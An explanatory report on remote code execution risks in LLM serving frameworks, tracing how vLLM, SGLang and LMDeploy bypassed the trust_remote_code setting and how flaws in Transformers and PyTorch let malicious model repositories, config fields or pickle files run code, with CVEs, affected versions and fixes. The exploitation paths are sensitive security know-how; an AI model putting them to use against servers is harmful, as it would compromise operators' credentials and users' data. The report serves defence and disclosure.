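# Remote code execution and trust_remote_code risks in LLM serving frameworks

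## How a serving framework loads a model, and where outside code can run

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider gets a machine to run code of their choosing. It is a long-standing risk for any software that takes files or messages from strangers, and that now includes the servers that run large language models. These servers use a serving framework, such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, to load a model and answer requests to it. Many operators don't train the model they serve but pick one from a model hub, a site that hosts models for download, and the framework fetches it by name. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, which held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

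Each model on a hub is stored in a repository, a set of files with a version history. The repository holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file, a tokenizer (the rules that cut text into the units a model reads) and sometimes Python code. A serving framework reads a stranger's files when it starts and strangers' messages once it is running. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to use either the files or the messages for remote code execution (RCE), in some cases even when the operator had switched off trust_remote_code, the setting that controls whether a repository's own Python can run.

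### One start-up, step by step

vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* uses the command `vllm serve Qwen/Qwen2-7B` as its example. The argument `Qwen/Qwen2-7B` is a name on the Hugging Face hub, made up of the publisher and the model. vLLM first looks for the model's `config.json`, a short text file that lists its type, dimensions and other settings. It checks a local folder named `Qwen/Qwen2-7B`, then the cache of earlier downloads, then the hub. Unless the operator passes a `--revision`, a fresh download gets the publisher's latest version from the repository's main branch.

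JSON is plain data, so parsing it doesn't run any code. But the values in the file, which an outsider wrote, affect which code vLLM then loads.

The first such value is model_type, which determines the configuration class, the Python class that interprets the remaining settings. vLLM checks its own list of known types, then the much longer list in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations. If neither list includes the type, Transformers looks in config.json for an auto_map entry, which names a Python class to fetch from the repository. Loading that class means importing a Python file that the publisher wrote. vLLM's developers note that this can cause arbitrary code execution, and vLLM allows it only when the operator has set `--trust-remote-code`.

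The architectures field then selects the model class, the code that does the computation. For Qwen2-7B the field holds Qwen2ForCausalLM. vLLM's registry contains a class of that name, so vLLM runs its own code. When the registry has no match, vLLM switches to the Transformers implementation. According to vLLM's *Supported Models*, a model that neither project contains can still run, but it needs an auto_map entry for the model class and, if it is on the hub, trust_remote_code. The model class is therefore a second place, separate from the configuration class, where Python from the repository can run.

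The tokenizer is a third place where outside code can run. vLLM loads it through Transformers, by default from the same repository as the model, though the operator can name a different one. An auto_map entry can point to a custom tokenizer class. The tokenizer also usually comes with a chat template, a small program in the template language Jinja2 that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A repository with no Python can therefore still contain code that the server executes. Whether a malicious template can do harm depends on how tightly the server restricts what Jinja2 can do.

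The framework then loads the weights. By default, vLLM looks for files in the safetensors format, which holds no code. If the publisher hasn't supplied any, vLLM falls back to PyTorch's older bin format. That format is based on pickle, Python's built-in object format, which can run code when a program reads it.

A running server consists of several processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists six for a machine with four GPUs: an API server that handles web requests, an engine core that schedules the work, and one worker per GPU that loads the weights and computes. One eight-GPU arrangement has seventeen. The API server and the engine core exchange messages through sockets from ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and vLLM also uses PyTorch's distributed-computing features to coordinate the workers. These channels carry bytes, which the receiving process has to turn back into program objects, a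 step known as deserialization. If the receiver uses pickle for that step, anyone who can send it a message can run code in that process.

vLLM's developers do not present these channels as safe. vLLM's *Security* describes all communication between machines in a deployment as insecure by default and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Even on a single machine, one PyTorch component that vLLM may start, the TCPStore, listens by default on every network interface, so any host that can reach the machine may be able to reach that port. The same page covers a quieter input, vLLM's cache directories. vLLM loads their contents without checking that nobody has altered them, and some of the cached formats can carry executable code.

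Finally, the API server opens its port and accepts requests. Most of what clients send is text, which the server passes through the chat template and the tokenizer. A client may also send the web address of an image, which the server fetches and decodes, or embeddings (arrays of numbers that stand in for text or media), which the server deserializes. Each extra kind of input exposes another parser to untrusted data. Operators can increase this exposure by letting clients load LoRA adapters (small add-on sets of weights) while the server runs, or by enabling a development mode that has an endpoint for calling arbitrary methods on the engine. vLLM's developers advise against both on servers that untrusted clients can reach.

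### Why some models ship Python

Weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. For a standard design, the configuration can name the design and the library supplies the code, but the library has no code for a new design. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a team that invents a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word positions has to distribute the Python that implements it, because otherwise every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Publishing the code with the weights lets people use the model on the day of release, before any library has adopted it.

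Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes configuration_deepseek.py, which defines a class named DeepseekV3Config. Transformers has since added a built-in configuration class for deepseek_v3, listed in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. The need for custom code (Python in the repository that must run for the model to load) is therefore often temporary.

The model-loading code in Hugging Face's Transformers version 5 uses the repository's class instead of the library's own whenever auto_map names one and trust_remote_code is on. If the setting is off, it uses the built-in class. An operator who copies an old launch command that includes the flag may therefore keep running a publisher's Python for a model that no longer needs it.

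### From an auto_map entry to running code

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that an `auto_map` entry can begin with a repository name, followed by two hyphens and the class name. This repository can differ from the one the user asked for. In an example in Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils.py*, the source file that handles the loading, a user loads `sgugger/another-bert-model` and the class comes from `sgugger/my-bert-model`.

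Transformers resolves the entry as follows:

1. It splits the text at the hyphens to find the repository, and at the dot to separate the file name from the class name.
2. It downloads the Python file, or takes it from the cache, and checks that the packages the file imports are installed.
3. It copies the file into a cache folder for modules, under a subfolder named after the exact commit, and does the same for any neighbouring files that the first one imports.
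4. It imports the file as a Python module, which executes it.
5. It picks the named class out of the module and returns it.

The order of the last two steps is the important part. Transformers wants one class, but it gets that class by executing the entire file. A harmless file shows the effect. Suppose greeting.py contains this:

```python
print("Hello from greeting.py")

class Greeter:
    pass
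```

A second program consisting only of the line `from greeting import Greeter` will print the greeting, even though it creates no Greeter and calls no function. Python's tutorial explains that the first time a program imports a file, Python runs the file's statements from top to bottom. A class definition is itself a statement, so Python has to run the file to define the class. The print statement could be replaced with anything the process has permission to do, such as reading a file, opening a connection or starting another program. That code would finish running before Transformers received the class.

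When a user pins a model to one commit, Transformers applies that commit to the code only if the code is in the same repository. If the class is in a second repository, the user has to pin its code separately by setting `code_revision`, which also defaults to the newest version on the main branch.

### What trust_remote_code should guarantee

According to Hugging Face's documentation, `trust_remote_code` is off by default, and turning it on allows custom code from the Hub to run on the user's machine. Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

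With `trust_remote_code` on, the repository's Python runs with the same privileges as any other Python process the user starts, as Siddiq and colleagues point out. There is no sandbox or list of permitted operations. The setting covers the configuration class, the model class, the tokenizer and any other repository that the `auto_map` entries bring in, and it still applies after the files change. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* strongly encourages users to load from a fixed commit, in case the author later adds malicious code to files the user has already reviewed.

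When `trust_remote_code` is off and Transformers has its own class for the model, it uses that class and does not run the repository's Python. If it has no such class, loading stops with an error. If a program leaves the setting unspecified, Transformers prompts the user to choose whether to run the code and does not run it if there is no answer within fifteen seconds.

The `trust_remote_code` setting also governs custom code in a folder on the user's own disk, so the word "remote" is a little misleading. It did not cover custom text-generation code in local folders until June 2026, when Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* extended the rule. Applying the rule to local folders makes sense because they are often repositories that somebody downloaded earlier.

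The guarantee also depends on when a loader checks `trust_remote_code`. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, issued *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) because one loader did not check the setting before fetching or saving Python from a repository. According to the notice, the standard loaders for configurations, models, tokenizers and image processors all check it first.

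The function that downloads and imports a class does not check the `trust_remote_code` setting itself. A comment in its source warns programmers to call it only for trusted repositories, which leaves the decision to whoever writes the calling code. A wrapper in vLLM now checks the setting immediately before calling the function. The protection works only if every piece of code that can reach the import first checks the value the operator actually chose. The documentation shows what the developers intended, but only code audits can establish whether every path complies.

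### Why reading a pickle can run code, and reading safetensors cannot

trust_remote_code concerns Python source files. Weights raise a different problem, because a file that looks like data may also contain instructions.

Pickle is risky because it can store almost any Python object. Many objects cannot be rebuilt by copying bytes into memory, so pickle lets an object specify, through a method named `__reduce__`, a function to call and its arguments. A stored calendar date, for instance, is rebuilt by calling Python's date constructor on certain values. The program loading the file calls whatever function the file names, and the format does not restrict the choice to constructors, so whoever prepares the file can name a function that does something else. Python's official pickle documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." A loading program can protect itself by refusing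 all functions outside a short approved list, as recent versions of PyTorch do by default. This protection depends on the program and its list because the file format provides none.

The safetensors format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function, so a publisher cannot put one in a file. Each file begins with a header that gives every array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the raw numbers. The reader copies those bytes into arrays of the stated shape. A bug in a particular reader could still cause trouble, as with any file format. Hugging Face developed safetensors to keep model files from running code, according to its *Security Policy*. Transformers tries safetensors first. If users also set the use_safetensors option, Transformers raises an error when the safetensors file is missing and never reads a pickle in its place.

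Safetensors protects only the weights. A repository can hold sound safetensors files next to a malicious modelling file, so the security policy treats remote code as a separate risk and gives separate advice for it. The protection also doesn't cover chat templates or config.json. The config file is the easiest to overlook because it is only text, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* records a flaw in which one field in that file could make Transformers download and run an attacker's Python, regardless of the `trust_remote_code` setting.

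### Three attackers

The steps of the start-up expose the server to different people, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The *repository attacker* controls files that the server loads. This may be the author of a malicious model or someone who has hijacked an honest author's account, and Siddiq and colleagues describe both. The difference matters to a cautious operator because an author working under a new name has to persuade people to download the model, typically by copying a known one and presenting it as an improvement, while a hijacker inherits the account's reputation, download count and existing users. Siddiq and colleagues also describe a third scenario, in which somebody tampers with files on the way to the user, in a mirror or a shared cache. The effect on the server is the same, but inspecting the original repository won't reveal the tampering.

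The *network peer* is an attacker who can connect to the ports that the server's processes use to communicate with each other. This attacker needs no influence over the model. In a well-separated deployment, only the operator's own machines can connect to these ports, so the attacker must first break into one of them. Without a firewall, the attacker may be anyone on the same network or even on the internet.

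The *API client* sends requests to the public interface, as any ordinary user does. Requiring an API key does not fully restrict this group in vLLM, because the key protects only paths that begin with /v1 and a few similar prefixes. The /invocations path reaches the same inference functions without a key. vLLM's developers recommend placing the server behind a reverse proxy that forwards only approved paths.

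trust_remote_code is relevant to the repository attacker alone. An operator who leaves it off has made no decision about who can reach the internal ports or what a client can send.

All three are after similar things. A serving process often holds credentials in its environment variables. vLLM's security guide lists the likely ones as the Hugging Face access token, cloud storage keys, and tokens for software registries and internal services. In deployments that span several machines through Ray, a system for distributing Python programs, vLLM by default copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker, so an attacker who breaks into the least protected worker can get the credentials of the whole deployment. The process also has access to users' prompts and the model's answers in readable form, the weights (which may be private), and expensive GPUs that an intruder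 could use for other work. It runs inside the operator's network, where it can often reach services that outsiders can't contact directly.

### How flaws are identified and scored

Most of what the public knows about these weaknesses comes from advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw, the affected versions and any fix. Publishers may revise an advisory after releasing it. CERT/CC first reported in its notice on Transformers that no patch was available, and a later revision lists a Transformers release, 5.17.0, among the vendor's references. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies one reported flaw, so different advisories can refer to the same one.

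Many advisories also give a CVSS score from 0 to 10, based on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how difficult that is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, and what damage follows. Scorers have to use judgement, so their ratings can differ. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) scores one flaw in Transformers at 7.7, "High", while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) scores it at 9.6, "Critical". The first scorer rated the attack as difficult and assumed that the attacker already had some privileges. The second assumed an easy attack that needed no privileges, and counted loss of service as part of the damage. Neither score measures how often attackers have exploited the flaw.

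## Flaws in vLLM that ignored the trust_remote_code setting

Between December 2025 and March 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws that caused vLLM to run Python code from a model repository even when the operator had left trust_remote_code off. Only an attacker who controls a model repository can exploit them, by getting the operator to load a malicious model.

Each patch fixed the code path described in its advisory, but two of the patches left another path vulnerable. vLLM 0.18.0 is the first release without any of the three flaws.

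### The Nemotron configuration class (CVE-2025-66448)

Nvidia's Nemotron Nano VL is a vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a language model. The nested `vision_config` block in its config.json describes the encoder. vLLM had its own configuration class for this model type, so it could start reading the configuration without requiring trust_remote_code.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the faulty code. When the configuration contained a `vision_config`, the class did the following:

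1. It looked in that block for an auto_map entry naming the encoder's configuration class, and stopped with an error if there was none.
2. It split the entry at the double hyphen into a repository name and a class name.
3. It passed both to the Transformers function that downloads and imports a class, which executed the Python file.
4. It created an object from the class.

Because of step 1, vLLM could not read a `vision_config` of this type without running outside code, so a benign Nemotron repository triggered the flaw just as a malicious one would. If an operator had left `trust_remote_code` off, vLLM still loaded the model when it should have refused to.

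The operator's trust_remote_code setting had no effect on these steps. vLLM's `get_config` function accepts the setting as an argument, but the Nemotron class never checked it, and the Transformers function that the class called relies on its caller to check it.

OSV describes an attacker who publishes a harmless-looking repository whose auto_map entry points to a second, malicious one. Reading every file in the first repository would not reveal the malicious code, because it contains no Python, only the entry naming a class. Pinning the first repository to a reviewed commit would not have helped either, because the faulty call did not specify a commit for the second.

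According to OSV, the vulnerable code was in a common loading path, so any program that used vLLM's utilities to read a configuration was at risk, not just servers. That included programs run in automated build jobs and on developers' own machines.

OSV lists every release from 0.0.1 until the fix in 0.11.1 as affected. That range is probably too wide, since vLLM only added support for Nemotron Nano VL in version 0.10.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-66448*, dates from 1 December 2025 and also gives 0.11.1 as the fixed version. The patch corrected how vLLM resolved auto_map entries while loading a configuration, but it did not cover the other places where vLLM called the same Transformers function.

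### The model registry (CVE-2026-22807)

One of those places was the model registry, which matches the architectures field in config.json to a model class. Unlike the Nemotron flaw, the registry flaw did not depend on a particular model family.

vLLM's documentation gives the order of events when a model's class comes from its repository. vLLM loads the configuration, then loads the class that auto_map names, then checks whether that class is compatible with its Transformers backend. The model's author declares compatibility in a line inside the class, so vLLM needs the class in memory before it can read the declaration. Getting the class into memory means executing the file. vLLM was running a publisher's code in order to find out whether it could use that code, and it did so without finding out whether the operator allowed it.

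OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) traces the flaw to `registry.py`, which tried to load the `auto_map` entries regardless of the `trust_remote_code` setting. This happened during start-up, before the server handled any request, so an API key or a request filter could not prevent it. The flaw also affected models in a local folder, so disconnecting a server from the hub would not have protected it from a malicious model already on its disk.

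The registry called Transformers through a small helper function, `try_get_class_from_dynamic_module`. In vLLM's source code from before the patch, the helper had parameters for the cache folder, network proxies, access token and revision, but none for trust_remote_code, so the registry could not have passed the setting on without a change to the helper. The helper also caught every error and returned an empty result, so a file that ran its code and then crashed would not have stopped the start-up at that point.

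The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0. The patch put the check inside the helper. In vLLM's later source code, trust_remote_code is a required argument, so calling the helper without it immediately raises a Python error. The helper then calls Transformers' own permission check before it imports anything. The call specifies that no built-in class is available, so a value of False always produces a refusal.

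The refusal is an error, which the helper catches along with all the others, so the operator sees at most a warning that vLLM could not load the class. This is safe, but somebody reading the log may not realise that the setting caused the failure and may look for a fault in the model.

### Two model files with a fixed True (CVE-2026-27893)

Neither the Nemotron configuration class nor the registry checked the trust_remote_code setting. In CVE-2026-27893, there was a check, but vLLM passed it the wrong value.

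OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) identifies two vLLM model files that hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` instead of using the operator's setting. `nemotron_vl.py` did this when it built the image encoder of a Nemotron model, and `kimi_k25.py` did it when it loaded the image processor for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Both files passed the hardcoded value to Hugging Face's loading functions, which do respect the setting they receive.

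The two earlier patches were already in place but did not affect these calls. They covered how vLLM loads configurations and how its registry searches for a model class, whereas the two model files load further components through different functions and did not use the helper that the developers had just strengthened. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, which describes the same flaw under a second identifier, classes it as an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws. That is fair if the patches were meant to make trust_remote_code reliable throughout vLLM, though both did fix the code they were written to repair.

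vLLM's developers had fixed the configuration class for a Nemotron vision-language model by December 2025, but a model file for the same family still hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` until the following spring.

OSV's advisory recommends replacing the constant in both files with the value from the operator's configuration. It also recommends a clear error when a component needs remote code that the operator has not allowed, which is more informative than the registry helper's general warning. vLLM 0.18.0 contains the patch.

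All fifteen releases from 0.10.1 through 0.17.1 had at least one code path that ignored the setting. Versions 0.10.1 to 0.11.0 contained all three flaws. Version 0.11.1 fixed the Nemotron flaw but still had the registry flaw and the flaw in the two model files. Version 0.14.0 fixed the registry flaw but not the one in the model files.

CVE-2026-27893 appears to be the latest in the series. The developers may have found every such call, or others may remain unreported.

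### The same error in SGLang and LMDeploy

In SGLang, the error occurred when loading tokenizers. *CVE-2026-7669* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes what happened when a caller set `trust_remote_code` to False and Transformers did not recognise the model's tokenizer class. Transformers version 5 safely returns a generic tokenizer in this case, but SGLang then retried with the setting changed to True and logged nothing. If the repository named a custom tokenizer class, its Python code ran during the retry.

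VulDB's *Submit #799263* reports that loading the same model with the setting off ran the repository's code when done through SGLang, but not when done directly through Transformers, the library beneath it. This places the fault in SGLang's retry. The report also says the process in SGLang's official Docker image runs as root, so the outsider's code would have full privileges inside the container.

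INCIBE lists all SGLang versions up to 0.5.9 as affected. Older releases built on Transformers version 4 may not reach the retry, because it depends on a type of result from version 5. INCIBE names no fixed version and says SGLang's developers did not respond to the reporter. Its record dates from early May 2026, so it doesn't show whether a later release contains a fix.

LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models, set `trust_remote_code` to True without requiring the user's permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) lists hardcoded True values in two files, `archs.py` and `utils.py`, which passed them to several Transformers functions that read a model's configuration and text-generation settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) covers the same practice under a second identifier and lists versions 0.12.3 and earlier as affected, with a fix in 0.13.0.

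vLLM and SGLang overrode a refusal, but LMDeploy gave its users no way to refuse. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) is careful about what follows from this. It rejects the description "network attack", because the user chooses the model and LMDeploy merely loads it. It also rejects "supply chain" in the classical sense, in which an attacker compromises a source that had been honest. What remains is an unsafe default that the user could neither see nor change. An attacker would still have to persuade somebody to load a malicious repository, or get control of the model path in a deployment's configuration.

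The LMDeploy advisory, in the copy at GCVE's *GHSA-9xq9-36w5-q796*, cites vLLM as an example of better practice because vLLM offers a command-line flag for the setting, while LMDeploy hardcoded it. The reporter examined LMDeploy's code on 2 May 2026, about five weeks after vLLM's own two hardcoded values were disclosed.

| Software | CVE | Affected versions | Cause | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
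| vLLM | CVE-2025-66448 | Before 0.11.1 | A configuration class imported the class named in auto_map without a check | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | The model registry imported classes named in auto_map without a check | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | Two model files passed a fixed True | 0.18.0 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7669 | Up to 0.5.9 | The tokenizer loader tried again with True after a call with False | None named as of May 2026 |
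| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-46517 and CVE-2026-46432 | Up to 0.12.3 | Configuration loading passed a fixed True, with no way to opt out | 0.13.0 |

The absence of LightLLM, Xinference, Text Generation Inference and TensorRT-LLM from the table does not mean that they are free of the error.

### Who was exposed

The vLLM bypasses mattered most to operators who had left `trust_remote_code` off and relied on that setting, for instance when trying a model from a publisher they did not know. They changed little for operators who had already turned it on, as vLLM sometimes instructs. For example, the launch command that vLLM (2026) published for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra includes `--trust-remote-code`.

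The number of such operators who loaded an affected model is unknown, since advisories give version numbers and the conditions for an attack but no count of the servers that met them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* says the flaw in the two model files mainly concerns deployments that load NemotronVL or KimiK25 models. However, the attacker chooses which architecture a malicious repository's configuration declares, so an operator who had never served Nvidia's or Moonshot's own models could still have been exposed by trying an unfamiliar repository that declared one of these architectures. Red Hat advises customers to load only trusted models and to restrict access to untrusted repositories on Hugging Face.

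Some operators may also have been running an affected vLLM inside another product. NVD's record for CVE-2026-27893 lists versions of Red Hat AI Inference Server, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI and Red Hat OpenShift AI as affected. Users of these products have to look for Red Hat's updated packages, because they can't tell from vLLM's release number alone whether they have the patch.

None of the vLLM advisories describes an actual attack. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because advisories describe faults in code, and the people who write them usually can't see what happens on other people's servers. Victims might not have noticed an attack either, since the Nemotron class loaded outside code silently and SGLang's retry left no line in the log. There is slightly more information about LMDeploy. OffSeq's threat-monitoring page, *CVE-2026-46517*, had no reports of exploitation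 by late October 2026, and the company's own sensors had recorded no attack traffic. OffSeq warns readers not to treat such gaps as evidence of safety.

### Why the error recurs, and where to check the setting

In all these frameworks the operator sets trust_remote_code once, and the software then has to carry the value to every function that might load outside code. Suppose a programmer needs to load one component of a model. There are three ways to write the call:

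```python
load_component(name, trust_remote_code=operator_choice)
load_component(name, trust_remote_code=True)
load_component(name)
```

The top line follows the operator's `trust_remote_code` setting. The middle line overrides it, as vLLM's two model files and LMDeploy did. The bottom line omits the argument, which is safe with Transformers' standard loaders but not with the function that imports a class without checking the setting. The Nemotron configuration class and the model registry both relied on that function.

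Even routine code in vLLM must pass trust_remote_code along explicitly. For example, one function in the configuration module only looks up the longest text that a model can handle, but it has to load the model's configuration to do so. It therefore reads trust_remote_code from its own arguments and passes it on. The value defaults to False, so if a caller omits it, the function refuses to run remote code.

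However, if a model needs custom code and a programmer omits the `trust_remote_code` argument, the model doesn't load, which tempts the programmer to hardcode `True` to clear the error. This is probably how the constants got into the two model files, though the advisories don't include a reason. Contributors have many opportunities to make this mistake. vLLM 0.10.0 alone contained 308 commits from 168 contributors, 62 of them new to the project, and added support for several new model families.

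Developers can fix each faulty call as it is reported, or they can put the check at one point that every call must pass through. The Nemotron patch fixed a single path, and the advisory for the two model files recommends a change at each call. These fixes are small and unlikely to break other models, but they don't prevent the same flaw in other files. The registry patch came closer to the second approach, because any code that uses the helper, including future code, now goes through the check.

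Even so, the helper could not have prevented CVE-2026-27893. Neither model file used it, and if they had, it would have accepted the True they set for trust_remote_code, because it relies on the value its caller passes. In a stricter design, the check would read the operator's choice from one protected place, and model files could not override it. Code that called Transformers directly could still bypass the check, so the developers would also have to forbid direct calls.

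Modular's serving framework MAX attaches the trust_remote_code setting to the object that represents the repository. Any function that receives this object also receives the setting, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to pass it separately. MAX also includes the setting in the key it uses to cache configurations, so a configuration loaded with permission isn't returned for a request without it. A programmer could still ignore the object and write True in a call to Transformers, but would have to do so deliberately.

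Searching the source code for `trust_remote_code=True` is an easy way to find constants like those in vLLM's model files and LMDeploy. It would have missed the flaws in the Nemotron configuration class and the registry, which came from a missing check. To find flaws like these, developers have to trace every call to the function that imports classes. They can also turn the setting off, load a repository that contains a harmless Python file, and see whether the file runs. The SGLang reporter's comparison with Transformers was such a test. Each model family needs its own test, because loading an ordinary text model would not run the code that loads Kimi's image processor.

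## Flaws in the Transformers and PyTorch libraries beneath the serving frameworks

A serving framework can enforce trust_remote_code throughout its own code and still run an outsider's Python, because it relies on two libraries to read much of what it downloads. Transformers interprets configurations and tokenizers, and PyTorch reads the older weight files. In October 2026, a change in Transformers stopped vLLM from loading custom code until Hugging Face fixed it in release 5.21.1 (Releasebot, *transformers Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Security flaws in these libraries reach the frameworks in the same way. Upgrading vLLM does not necessarily remove them, so operators also have to know which versions of Transformers and PyTorch their server uses.

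### A configuration field that chose a kernel (CVE-2026-4372)

Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each part of a text matters to every other part. Several implementations give the same result at different speeds. The small programs that do such computations on a GPU are called kernels, and fast kernels can be tedious to compile. In March 2025, with Transformers 4.50.0, Hugging Face introduced Hub Kernels, which lets people publish compiled kernels on its hub as Python packages for others to download.

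A later refactoring of this feature made it possible for a line in a model's config.json to choose the package. Pluto Security, in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, traced what happened when a user loaded such a model:

1. Transformers parsed config.json and set a few well-known fields, such as the vocabulary size, on a configuration object.
2. A general loop then copied every remaining field onto the object, under whatever name the file gave it.
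3. One name that the loop accepted was `_attn_implementation_internal`, which holds the choice of attention implementation. By convention, the leading underscore tells Python programmers that a value is for the library's internal use, but Python does not enforce this.
4. While building the model, Transformers read the value. If it looked like the name of a hub repository (an owner and a repository separated by a slash), Transformers took it for a kernel.
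5. The kernel loader downloaded the package from that repository and imported it, which executed its code.

None of these steps checked trust_remote_code. Hugging Face had designed the setting for custom model code, and Hub Kernels was a separate way of importing Python from the hub. The user saw no warning, and the model could load normally afterwards.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers deleted the internal field when it saved a configuration, and it replaced the public field `attn_implementation` with the calling program's value when it read one. But it neither deleted nor replaced the internal field when reading a configuration, which was the only case that mattered here.

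As with the Nemotron flaw in vLLM, the malicious code could be in a second repository, but the first repository's config.json contained the field `_attn_implementation_internal`. Pluto Security recommends searching downloaded configurations for this field and treats its presence as a warning sign. This is a good test because Transformers removes the field whenever it saves a configuration, so a file that an honest publisher saved with the library should not have it.

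The attack worked on Transformers 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed the optional kernels package, either separately or through `transformers[kernels]` or `transformers[all]`. Pluto Security argues that this condition concentrated the risk on valuable targets, since people with GPU servers are the most likely to want fast kernels. That is plausible, but the company also describes the package as the default in every GPU-accelerated inference setup. That claim is hard to reconcile with its own download counts of about 1.7 million for kernels and 232 million for the vulnerable versions of Transformers. Download counts don't show how many machines have the software, but most installations of the vulnerable versions probably lacked the package.

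GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, a wider range than Pluto Security's. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company identified the change that introduced the vulnerable path. The GCVE page also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had recorded no exploitation as of 26 May 2026, only two days after the CVE became public.

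Hugging Face fixed the flaw with two changes in Transformers 5.3.0. The loop now skips the internal fields `_attn_implementation_internal` and `_experts_implementation_internal`. The kernel loader now loads kernels only from the hub's official kernels-community organisation unless trust_remote_code is on.

The first change closes only one way of getting a bad value into the field. The second is more valuable because it guards the import itself, so it would still work if an attacker found another way to set the field. However, it makes an exception for kernels-community, whose Python code Transformers can run even with trust_remote_code off, so users of the kernels package also depend on the security of that organisation's accounts.

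### Why a list of forbidden fields is weaker

The repaired loop copies everything except two forbidden fields. It could instead have copied nothing except a set of approved ones. In simplified form, with invented names, the two designs look like this:

```python
# A list of forbidden fields
if name not in {"_internal_a", "_internal_b"}:
    setattr(config, name, value)

# A list of allowed fields
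if name in {"vocab_size", "hidden_size"}:
    setattr(config, name, value)
```

Suppose a developer later adds a third internal field, `_internal_c`, which also affects what code the library loads, and forgets about the list. The first design lets any publisher set the new field from config.json as soon as the release is out, while the second design prevents this.

Pluto Security considers a list of allowed fields a more robust long-term solution than a list of forbidden fields, because omissions are easier to notice. If a developer forgets to allow a field, something breaks, such as a model that needs it, and a user soon complains. Forgetting to forbid a field breaks nothing, so an attacker may be the first to notice.

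Accepting only approved fields would also be more work. Transformers reads configurations for many architectures, each with its own fields, and people who publish custom models add new ones, so a single approved list would reject many harmless files. Each configuration class could declare its own fields, but older repositories often contain leftover fields that no class declares, and the developers would have to decide whether to ignore them or stop with an error. This may be why they chose the smaller change, which they merged within about a day of proposing it.

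An easier option between the two is to reject configurations with unexpected underscore-prefixed fields before loading them, which Pluto Security recommends to companies that build machine-learning platforms. That check would have stopped CVE-2026-4372 but missed the next flaw, in which the dangerous field had an ordinary name.

### A trust setting taken from the downloaded file (CVE-2026-5241)

LightGlue is a vision model that matches points between two photographs. It depends on a second model, a detector, to find the points, so a LightGlue configuration contains the detector's configuration. The detector can be a model that Transformers doesn't include and needs custom code to load.

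According to OSV, the LightGlue configuration class took the value of trust_remote_code, which controls whether remote code may run, from the downloaded config.json and passed it to the nested loading calls. If the publisher had set it to True in that file, the nested calls received True even when the user had loaded the model with trust_remote_code set to False.

The user's `trust_remote_code=False` had no effect because it applied only to the outer call, which needed no custom code since Transformers has a built-in class for LightGlue. The nested call did need custom code, but by then Transformers was using the publisher's setting. The function that checks the permission worked correctly and allowed the import because it received True, much as Hugging Face's loaders did when two of vLLM's model files passed them a hardcoded True. Here, though, the wrong value came from the publisher, whom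 the setting is supposed to restrain, rather than from a programmer.

A list of allowed fields would not have helped by itself, because the class used trust_remote_code as one of its own settings and a developer compiling the list would probably have included it. The mistake was to store the permission in the model's configuration. The publisher provides that file to state facts about the model, such as its vocabulary size, but only the user should decide whether to run code.

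Sources differ on which versions are vulnerable. One OSV entry lists only Transformers 5.2.0, and another lists every release up to 5.2.0, including some that are years older than LightGlue. Red Hat says the flaw was introduced with LightGlue in 4.53.0 and that Hugging Face fixed it in 5.5.0. If Red Hat is right, operators who moved to 5.3.0 to fix the kernel flaw still had this one, and a scanner using OSV's ranges would not have flagged it.

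### PyTorch's weights_only mode

The PyTorch flaws concern weights, which `torch.load` reads from pickle-based files. Setting `weights_only=True` turns on the restricted reader, which refuses functions outside an approved list. This design is stronger than that of the loop in Transformers.

In April 2025, security researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run code through `torch.load` even in its restricted mode, `weights_only=True`. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-32434), the flaw mattered because PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe, so people had adopted it specifically to protect themselves from malicious files. The advisory doesn't explain how the file got past the restrictions. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes the flaw, and OSV lists earlier releases as vulnerable.

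Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in the same mode. It became public in January 2026. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions, such as one that stores a value in a dictionary under a given key. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the restricted reader carried out this instruction on objects that weren't dictionaries, which corrupted the program's memory. A file could also declare a different number of array elements than it contained. An attacker who can corrupt memory in a controlled way can sometimes use that to run code, but the advisory describes code execution only as a possible result.

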